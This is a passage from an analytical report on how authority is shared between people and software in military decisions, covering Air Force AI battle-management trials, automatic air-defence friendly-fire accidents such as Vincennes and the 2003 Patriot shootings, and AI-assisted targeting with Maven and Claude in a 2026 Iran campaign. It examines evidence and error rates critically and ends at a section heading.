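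Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* identifies who judged the plans, whether the judges knew which were machine-made, or how many they scored. If each plan either passed or failed, a score of 97% requires at least 29 plans (28 passes) and a score of 48% at least 21 (10 passes). With these minimums, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 82% to 99.9% for the tool and 26% to 70% for people. The intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, this calculation treats every plan as a separate test, and ten plans for the same problem may all pass or fail for the same reason.

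Whether the judges knew where each plan came from matters more when they decide if a plan is "tactically valid" than when they check if an aircraft has enough fuel for a route, because tactical validity can involve opinion. A judge might favour a neat machine-made plan over a hurried handwritten one, or distrust it because a machine wrote it.

The comparison also sets the best of six tools against people in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results slightly inflates its score. If all six tools were really right 90% of the time and each wrote 29 plans, there would be a 74% chance that at least one scored 97% or better. Luck could therefore add several points, but it could not turn 48% into 97%. An air force can also buy the best tool and ignore the others, so the best score is a fair guide to what software could do under those conditions. The equivalent figure for people would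 be the best crew's score, which the published comparison does not include.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the crews worked under several handicaps. The organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems that involved several services. Most had experience mainly in air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience in electronic warfare. The real networks and performance data are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified substitutes.

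The substitute data was new to the software too, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent and tables of weapon performance. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The best software did not have this problem, but its developers had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form it could use. The minute it took to produce a plan does not include the time they spent on this. If a commander's guidance changed or new weapon data arrived during a battle, somebody might have to repeat some of that work.

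DASH 3 cannot separate the benefit of automated planning from the benefit of a good reference table, because it had no third group of crews with the cleaned data in searchable form but no software to write plans. In the Navy's earlier display experiments, officers did better when a computer helped them remember and left the decision to them.

The result is still relevant despite these handicaps, because people in war regularly face problems they have not trained for, and linking forces across services will probably make this more common. DASH 3 is reasonable evidence that well-prepared software can write workable plans for unfamiliar problems faster and more reliably than a stressed crew with mixed experience, but it is poor evidence about how software compares with veterans doing familiar work. Klein's fire commanders and chess players performed best at familiar work.

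The trial also left a known weakness largely untested. Weather had caused the example error in DASH 2, but Henley reports that the DASH series did not fully integrate it into the simulations. Organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. The 97% therefore does not establish that developers had taught the software to match sensors to cloud cover. A plan can ignore the weather without containing a false statement, so Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations does not establish this either, if the word means invented facts.

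### What a viable plan leaves undecided

The 48% is the share of the crews' options that passed, not the rate at which the crews would have given workable orders. If a crew offered three options per problem, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, 86% of problems would have at least one viable option. The outcome would then depend on whether the commander recognised it. With the software, the outcome would also depend on the person reviewing the plans. At 97%, about one plan in 33 fails, and a reviewer who has just approved 30 good ones may not check the next one carefully.

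A viable plan can still be bad if, for example, it uses the last long-range missiles on a minor target or leaves a tanker exposed an hour later. The published accounts do not describe testing the plans against an enemy who reacts to them. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute, and that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

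The Air Force had meant to measure more than it has reported. Its request for proposals, which BidNet Direct reproduces, lists these questions about people and software working together:

- How many opportunities for a decision do they recognise or miss?
- How fast do they decide?
- How accurate are their decisions?
- How confident is the human operator in the solution?

The announced 97% applies to plans that the software wrote. The accuracy of people and software together would be better evidence about who should hold authority, since reviewers can reject good plans as well as bad ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point. Her remark suggests that crews edited plans as well as approving them, so a score for the finished plans would be especially useful.

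Ohlund is not a neutral source, because he earlier commanded the squadron that hosts the trials and now leads the team whose programme they support (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). But he also volunteered most of the reservations about DASH 3, which is some reason to think he was not simply promoting the result.

Even if the 97% figure is accurate, it does not justify removing human approval. If a mobile missile launcher will leave its position in 15 minutes, a crew that needs 19 minutes to write a plan without software is too late to use its authority over the strike. Software that writes a plan in one minute leaves the crew up to 14 minutes, minus the weapon's travel time, to check and change the plan. Faster drafting can therefore make human authority more useful. It supports delegation only when the time left after drafting is too short for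 any real check.

### An older comparison with disguised plans

About two decades before DASH, researchers ran a smaller comparison that dealt with the problem of biased judges. They tested CADET, a program that helped turn a rough sketch of an Army operation into a synchronisation matrix, a timetable of what each unit does and when. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes the experiment's five scenarios, each a brigade attack. Nine Army and Marine officers, all majors or above and mostly on active duty, graded the plans.

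The researchers prepared each scenario's plan in four versions:

| | Looks human-made | Looks machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a military staff | The original | The same plan in the program's style |
| Written with CADET | The same plan with spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations | The original |

The two versions in a row have the same content, so comparing them shows whether judges react to appearance. Comparing the two in a column, which look the same, shows whether judges prefer the staff's content or the program's.

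*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET's plans and the staffs' plans received very similar grades. The staff plans took about 16 person-hours each and the CADET plans about 20 minutes, a 48-fold reduction in labour. The reduction in elapsed time would have been smaller but still large, since four officers could put in 16 person-hours in four hours.

The comparison used only nine judges and five scenarios, so it cannot rule out a modest difference in quality, and grading plans on paper does not test whether they would have worked in combat. CADET also did the narrower part of the job, because the sketch already settled the general scheme of the attack. Its designers expected the program to work with a human decision-maker.

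The older result makes one of the Air Force's claims less novel. Long before current AI, officers who did not know which plans came from software judged them as good as a staff's written plans, and the software needed a fraction of the labour. The claim that software is twice as likely as people to produce a viable plan is new. It comes without a published description of comparable precautions, although the DASH organisers could have disguised the plans with little effort.

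### Putting the tools in a chain

The Air Force combined the three functions in May 2026, in a trial called MASH. Six companies and a military team supplied the software, and members of the Space Force worked alongside the battle managers. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, each simulation used three tools by different developers. One proposed actions, the next matched weapons or units to them, and the last built courses of action from the matches. An "orchestrator" program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

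Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could finish five or six in the same time. That is about ten minutes each. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* also reports that the number and quality of courses of action rose markedly during the second week.

Some of that improvement may have come from practice. The crews evaluated the tools while the developers sat behind them and made changes. This helps developers build software, but it is a weak way to measure how well the software works, because developers who revise a tool after each run may fit it to the scenarios in use. To find out how far the improvement carries over, the organisers would have to test the final version on scenarios the developers had not seen, with crews who had not helped to build it.

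Errors can also accumulate when tools are chained together. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final result is right 91% of the time. This falls to 73% if each tool is right 90% of the time, and to 67% for 13 steps at 97% each. A real chain might be more accurate, because a later tool or a person may catch an earlier mistake, but it might also hide the mistake. The last tool could build an excellent plan around the wrong weapon, and an officer who sees only the finished plan would have to work backwards to find out why that weapon was there.

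Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the MASH data was still under way and that early trends pointed to much faster decisions, but he gave no accuracy figures. The Air Force announced a further DASH trial in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and software displayed performance measures for runs with and without the companies' tools. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no speed or accuracy figures, so the best-known numbers still come from DASH 3.

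The next problems will be harder to score. Ohlund said that the trials were moving towards ambiguous situations in which crews must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Officers who weigh losses differently could choose different plans. A judge can still check whether each plan is feasible, but needs a commander's priorities to decide which is better. The result then partly measures how well the crew or the software followed those priorities.

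Officials on the programme also use "on the loop" in a way that can mislead. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a person on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has made, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. As this report uses the terms, that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the host squadron, said the human would always be the final decision-maker. Under Ohlund's version, however, the computer determines which options that person sees and in what order.

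### Dogfights and the value of a clear score

Software has beaten people more clearly in simulated air combat. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA had companies build programs to fly a simulated F-16. The winning program, by Heron Systems, finished ahead of seven other companies' entries and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot, who flew in virtual reality, five fights to none. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) concludes that an AI can manoeuvre an aircraft with precision that may surpass human abilities.

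The program's win in all five fights makes it likely that it was better than this pilot in this simulator, but gives no precise estimate of how much better. If the two had been equally good, the program would still have had about a 3% chance of winning all five. The result also comes from a single pilot, who cannot represent all pilots.

The larger limit is that a dogfight mostly tests control of the aircraft. The program gets new information many times a second, each movement takes effect quickly, and the fight ends with a winner. Developers can run such a simulation repeatedly and keep whatever changes win more often. Before the fight starts, someone has decided that the other aircraft is an enemy, that the fight is worth having, and how much it matters to survive.

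The value placed on losing an aircraft can change whether a program should attack. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of shooting down the enemy and a 50% chance of losing one's own aircraft, while breaking off scores 0. If a victory scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the attack has an expected score of 0.6, so the program should attack. If a loss scores −1, the expected score is 0.1 and the program should still attack. If a loss scores −2, the expected score is −0.4 and the program should break off. The flying is equally skilful in all three cases, but the right choice depends on whether the squadron has spare aircraft, whether a tanker needs protection, and what the commander is trying to achieve that day. A 5–0 score does not measure how well software would set those values, which is the part of the decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment.

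Developers can apply the method to planning if they can score plans. *On games and simulators* describes a war-gaming aid by Schwartz and colleagues that treats a course of action as a set of tasks with start times. It uses a genetic algorithm, which makes many variations of a plan, keeps those that score best, and combines and varies them again. The aid produced expert-level recommendations. But such a search selects plans only by their score. If the simulated enemy never jams a radio, a plan that works without one scores no higher for it, and the algorithm may discard that plan for being slower.

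Crews may also decline to use software that performs well in a simulator. The War Zone reports that in earlier DARPA tests with AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. One pilot's reaction does not establish a trend, and he may have been wrong about the danger. But his choice was the opposite of automation bias, and simulated contests between a program and a pilot cannot reveal such behavior because neither side can switch the other off.

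## Automatic air defences in service and their accidents

Since the 1980s, several air defence weapons have been able to fire without a person approving each shot. Crews can switch this ability on or off as their orders allow. These weapons' record is the nearest thing to a wartime test of letting machines decide when to fire. The table shows how people and machines share the work in three of these weapons and in a safety system on US fighters, which fires nothing but can take control from the pilot.

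| System | What people settle beforehand | What the machine does in the moment | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The mode, and the rules on which tracks it covers | Tracks objects and prepares engagements; in fully automatic mode, also fires | Withhold the command to fire, or order the crew to break off |
| Phalanx gun | When automatic fire is on | Finds, follows and fires at fast objects closing on the ship | Press the hold-fire control |
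| Patriot, semi-automatic | Criteria for each kind of threat, and rules of engagement | Classifies tracks and supports the engagement | Do nothing, since it fires only with approval |
| Patriot, automatic | The same, plus which threats automatic mode covers | Classifies tracks and fires | Halt the engagement, keep launchers on standby, or abort the missile in flight |
| Ground-collision avoidance | How close to the ground it may let the aircraft get | Takes control and climbs | Override it with the controls |

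Aegis applies whatever rules its crew has entered, but a rule about hostile aircraft works properly only if tracks are labelled correctly. The radar measures an object's position, altitude and speed. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, and that this still required human judgement. If a sailor labels an airliner as a hostile fighter while Aegis is set to fire automatically at hostile tracks, the system will fire at the airliner.

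Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry to shoot down missiles that have got past their other defences. Its range is only about a mile, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in roughly five seconds and one flying at 900 metres per second covers in less than two. The gun's own radars detect objects approaching the ship at high speed, and its computer opens fire and corrects the aim by tracking the shells. A sailor can stop it, but hardly anyone can judge a radar track in two seconds. The crew therefore has to exercise its judgement mainly beforehand, when it decides whether to leave the gun in automatic mode while, for example, a friendly helicopter is returning.

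Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles, in which the computer ran the battle once it was authorised to do so.

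That logic made sense for Safeguard, which was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence a decision other than by stopping it. The Army therefore told crews at first not to use that mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for an operator to direct each step.

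The ground-collision avoidance system holds authority for the shortest time. It compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain and does nothing while the pilot still has room to recover. Just before a crash becomes unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including a student who blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

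The case for machine authority here is both that an unnecessary climb does little harm and that an unconscious pilot cannot decide in time. Saves are also unusually easy to verify, because the flight recorder shows that the aircraft was heading for the ground. By contrast, when a Patriot crew rightly holds fire, there may be no evidence that anyone was in danger. But a count of saves leaves out the times when the system made an aircraft climb unnecessarily.

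### Five shootings compared

The accidents below involve two Aegis cruisers, two Patriot units and an allied air force. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmitters, such as Patriot's.

| Shooting | Time to decide | What the equipment showed | What people believed | Who could approve the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, by USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 4 minutes from the captain's first warning, under 1 minute at the end | An aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code | A fighter diving at the ship | The captain, with his superior's agreement |
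| RAF Tornado, by Patriot, March 2003 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile | The same | The battery's crew, in self-defence |
| US Navy F/A-18, by Patriot, April 2003 | Unclear; two batteries reported it seconds apart | A ballistic missile | The same | The command centre above the batteries |
| US Navy F/A-18, by USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unclear; two launches within about a minute | Tracks with the label "unknown" | An anti-ship missile | The captain |
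| Three US F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Hostile aircraft | Unknown |

### Correct data and a wrong belief

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. Vincennes shot it down seven minutes later, killing all of the about 290 people on board.

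The ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing normally in its assigned corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared the recordings with the crew's testimony and found that two of the crew's beliefs did not match the recordings.

The first was that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a single reply in a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment received replies from a chosen distance, and he had left it set on the airport instead of following the aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

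The second was that the aircraft was diving. A petty officer kept calling out a falling altitude over the voice circuit, reportedly yelling by the end, although the readout at his station would have shown the altitude rising. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own readout, and told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three other members of the team supported the petty officer, but may not have reached the same view independently. Fogarty concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

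Captain Rogers of Vincennes had the authority to fire but asked for agreement first. He told the regional task force that he meant to fire on the aircraft at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away, and the task force commander agreed on condition that Rogers warned the aircraft first. The task force had the airline schedule, which listed Flight 655 as departing 27 minutes before it actually took off. But the schedule was in the operations office, and nobody had plotted it in the room where the staff were following the battle.

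The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have kept its first designation, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Under that designation, the aircraft counted as a threat until someone proved otherwise.

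One weakness in Crowe's argument is that Rogers had already waited once. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because his sensors had picked up none of the radar signals that an attacking fighter might send, so learning the correct altitude might have made him wait again. But he had little time left. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, so at nine miles it was less than two minutes from the ship.

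If Aegis had had authority to fire, it would have avoided the crew's error about the altitude, but it would still have used the label of "fighter" that a sailor gave the airliner. Under a rule to fire at unresponsive fighters within 20 miles, it would have shot down the airliner sooner than Rogers did. The case is therefore a stronger argument for better displays than for automatic fire.

The reviewers drew a similar conclusion and left engagement authority with the captain. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. He also suggested that the large screens, which could not then show altitude as it changed, show whether a contact was climbing or descending. Crist proposed testing how stress affects crews. He also censured the air-defence adviser for passing on false information, but the defence secretary withdrew the censure on Crowe's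 recommendation.

An earlier accident had pushed captains towards firing. After Iraq mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the US military revised its rules to stress that a ship did not have to wait to be shot at. Ships were also supposed to warn approaching aircraft, but a warning could itself put an aircraft at risk. A month before Vincennes fired, USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The airliner turned as instructed and had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

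### Wrong answers from the machine

In the two Patriot shootings during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system itself misclassified friendly aircraft. The first was an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The crew checked for a friend-or-foe reply, received none and fired, killing both airmen.

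The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the wrong category to the criteria in Patriot's software. They covered many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and so were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found several other failures:

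- The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit did not warn the crew.
- The battery could send encrypted identification requests, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

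If the Tornado had correctly answered Patriot's identification signal, the crew would not have fired. Waiting would probably also have prevented the shot, because Patriot would have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed.

A human check did not help here. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew obeyed the rules of engagement and that Central Command called the shot "perceived self-defense". But the crew had almost no information that the machine lacked, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. A person in that position can delay firing, which would have been valuable, but can hardly judge the target independently.

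On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of how this happened differ. In Central Command's version, as summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre in charge of them all mistook the jet for a missile, each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Agreement between two batteries of the same type is weak confirmation, because the same fault can mislead both.

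According to Hawley, the officer in charge did not mean to fire. After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units had stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, which gave commanders time for a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the jet instead.

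The two accounts may describe the same order. With the batteries in automatic mode, only the launchers' standby status prevented a shot, so making the launchers ready meant firing, whatever the officer intended. Keeping them on standby meant that the crew in effect had to approve a shot rather than veto it, but the control they used to approve it was also the one that readied the launchers. A separate approval button would have let the crew prepare without firing.

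An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody. Responsibility went back to long before the engagement. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the warning did not reach the training courses. Crews practised routines until they were good at them, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

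The investigations led to different recommendations. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended more operator control. It considered automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks, but not for a month with only nine missile engagements and many friendly aircraft in the sky. Hawley's team also called for effective human control, but with more expert crews. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even with somebody at the console. Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can watch a screen attentively for long periods when nothing happens.

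The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, went further and withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to request approval to engage a ballistic missile, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. There were no more ballistic missiles to engage after the order.

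More operator control is better when missiles are few and friendly aircraft are many. Hawley himself accepts that operators could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles and should then let the system operate automatically. Someone has to recognise which situation a battery is in and change the mode before the missiles arrive, which is difficult.

### Information that did not reach the shooter

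Failures between units contributed to both Patriot accidents, and contributed even more on the night that Gettysburg fired on two of its own carrier's jets. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share data, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to *Five minutes of chaos* in Air Force Times. Observers aboard Gettysburg then came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. When the cruiser fired at about 11:25 p.m., the jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The sailors trusted both Link 16 and the faulty friend-or-foe equipment, so they had no reason to doubt the label.

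Gettysburg had been in the area for only three days. She and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and one official from the strike group complained that a two-day joint exercise had left no time to try again when something went wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) likewise attributes the accident to too little joint training and a lack of cohesion. It also mentions a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the naval term for sailors speaking up when they think a superior is wrong.

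Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". Crowe had written that Rogers, given what was in his mind, had "no other prudent or responsible course". The facts partly explain the difference, since Rogers was under attack from gunboats and his own team had told him that a fighter was diving at him. But Crowe was also writing about a foreign airliner during a confrontation with Iran, which he held principally responsible. Verdicts from such different reviewers don't reliably show which captain made the better decision.

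The Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about Gettysburg, so it is unclear what the Navy will change. The admiral overseeing the investigation advised sending the report to dozens of units. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk from worn equipment and limited practice. He had far more time to act on that risk than the captain had to decide whether a track was hostile.

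Less is known about the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and the accident may not have involved automatic weapons. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot hit all three jets with three missiles. According to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, the Journal relied on three people familiar with the early findings, and Reuters could not verify their account. All six crew members ejected and survived.

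Later evidence supports the finding of friendly fire. The Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026), *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. The visible damage fits a small missile fired from behind better than a large one fired from the ground, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*. The damage is consistent with the Journal's account but does not prove it.

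If the account is right, a pilot made the same mistake three times with a weapon he had to fire himself. Human judgement would have failed with a human fully in the loop, though much of the cause could lie outside the cockpit. An Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were on high alert in crowded airspace. Investigators were checking whether the identification equipment worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight routes, and whether the two sides could communicate. It is not yet clear whether a controller on the ground ordered the attack, and therefore who held engagement authority.

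In a similar mistake in 2003, a US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was the enemy's. The Defense Science Board counted this as a third friendly-fire incident, along with the two shootings by Patriots. Removing automatic fire would not have prevented it.

### The engagements that went right

An accident investigation begins with a shot that went wrong, so it cannot show how often such shots go right. Suppose two ships each shoot down one friendly jet, but one has dealt correctly with 1,000 other tracks and the other with 50. Their accident reports could be identical, although the second ship's error rate is about 20 times as high.

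Investigations also miss most of the shots that people prevented. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire on it. The public knows this only because investigators were already examining the other two. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in Patriot's automatic mode during the 1991 war. Without a count of such cases, nobody can say how often a human check works.

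Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in 2003, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

Patriot's record on missed threats looks better. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews let another six missiles go because of where they were going to land. But this record is also compatible with a system that would fail to engage as many as 28% of such threats over a longer war.

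Patriot's rate of wrongful firings seems very low when measured per flight but alarming when measured per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same month, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights, yet these mistakes made up 18% of its engagements. Friendly flights outnumbered the missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of the engagements. To keep mistakes down to 1% of engagements with the same nine missiles, Patriot could have shot down only one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights.

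These figures cover Patriot and its crews together and do not separate automatic from semi-automatic shots. They therefore cannot show whether a crew with more authority would have saved the two aircraft or let a missile through.

The Red Sea fighting of 2023 to 2025 should provide a larger sample, but the available figures count different things. A chart in the Gettysburg investigation shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack US Navy forces between October 2023 and December 2024, but ships may not have fired at every one. Gettysburg's two shots at friendly jets would be about 1% of all engagements if ships had engaged 200 of these attacks, and about 4% if they had engaged only 50.

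The count of attacks also leaves out the airliners and returning jets that crews identified correctly and left alone, and it combines different modes and weapons. To compare human with machine authority, a navy would have to record for every track what the object turned out to be, which mode the system was in, how much time remained and whether a person intervened. Aegis ships could supply much of this data. Even in 1988, investigators could use tapes from the Aegis cruiser Vincennes to reconstruct which buttons the crew had pressed and what each operator's console was showing.

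## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

A military planning air strikes chooses its targets and often the day it attacks, while an air defence crew has to respond to whatever flies at it. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began striking Iran. In the American part, Operation Epic Fury, staffs used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir. On the first day, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab.

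### From intelligence to an order

Maven began in 2017 as a program for finding objects in drone footage, which analysts had been searching frame by frame. It now combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, radar signals and electronic communications. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to consult eight or nine systems but could now identify a target and choose how to strike it on one screen.

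Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the planning process in six steps, following Shashank Joshi of The Economist. The last column draws on its account of Maven and on Stanley's:

| Step | Who does it | What Maven can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for options in a given scenario | The commander | No role reported |
| Build a database of possible targets, and a "no strike" list of sites such as schools | Intelligence staff | Compares databases and new data, and proposes targets |
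| Match targets with munitions | A specialist called a weaponeer | Suggests a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack |
| Advise on the consequences of each strike | A lawyer | No role reported |
| Turn the database into a war plan | Planning staff | Generates courses of action |
| Write orders for the units | Operations staff | Lets staff act on a chosen target from the same screen |

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, so a human was formally in the loop for each strike. But most of the people who approve a strike see the site only after Maven has sorted it and matched it to a weapon. They can reject it, but they cannot tell from the proposal how old the underlying record is unless the display shows the date.

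### What the language model did

Since late 2024, staff have also been able to use Maven through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a dispute over limits on its use. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, describes Claude's job as letting people work with Maven in ordinary language. Other accounts differ on how much more it did:

- Defense One calls Claude an add-on. Maven could already combine data and assess damage without it, and Claude did not itself recommend targets but helped to coordinate the other software.
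- Klare writes that the combined system could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.
- Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Washington Post for a stronger claim, that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

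These accounts may describe the same events. Suppose an officer asks for the 50 coastal radar stations that most threaten American ships. Claude might turn the request into a database search, let other software run it, and put the results into a readable list. One observer would call Claude an interface, while another would say it produced the list.

The two roles lead to different mistakes. A model that only translates requests might search the wrong area, which an officer could discover by repeating the search by hand. But a model that ranks the sites itself might give convincing reasons for a poor ranking, and only someone who knew the sites would notice. No public record of the requests and answers shows which role Claude had, and none of these accounts shows that it selected the school.

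Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark is weak evidence about Maven because it dates from 2025 and has models answer from memory, while Maven gives them records. But a model that reports a record accurately will also repeat any error in it.

### A target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Pigman cites. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

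A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and 300 to 500 a day is one every three to five minutes. These are average intervals between targets, not review times, because many people review targets in parallel and staffs prepare many targets long before a war. For example, 20 teams each working ten hours a day could spend 12 minutes on each of 1,000 targets if they had one day, or an hour on each if they had five. The Pentagon has not published how many teams it had or how long they worked.

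Writers on the campaign often say that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, a figure that predates the campaign. *Beyond Targeting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces it to a demonstration several years ago by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used a team of 20 for targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. This comparison of staff numbers does not show that the smaller team chose targets as accurately.

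Cutting staff can also remove unplanned checks. Suppose each person who handles a target's file has a 5% chance of noticing that a barracks has become a school, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person notices is about 40% with ten people and 10% with two. The other eight may have done work that software does better, such as copying coordinates, but one of them might have noticed the school while doing it.

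### How the school became a target

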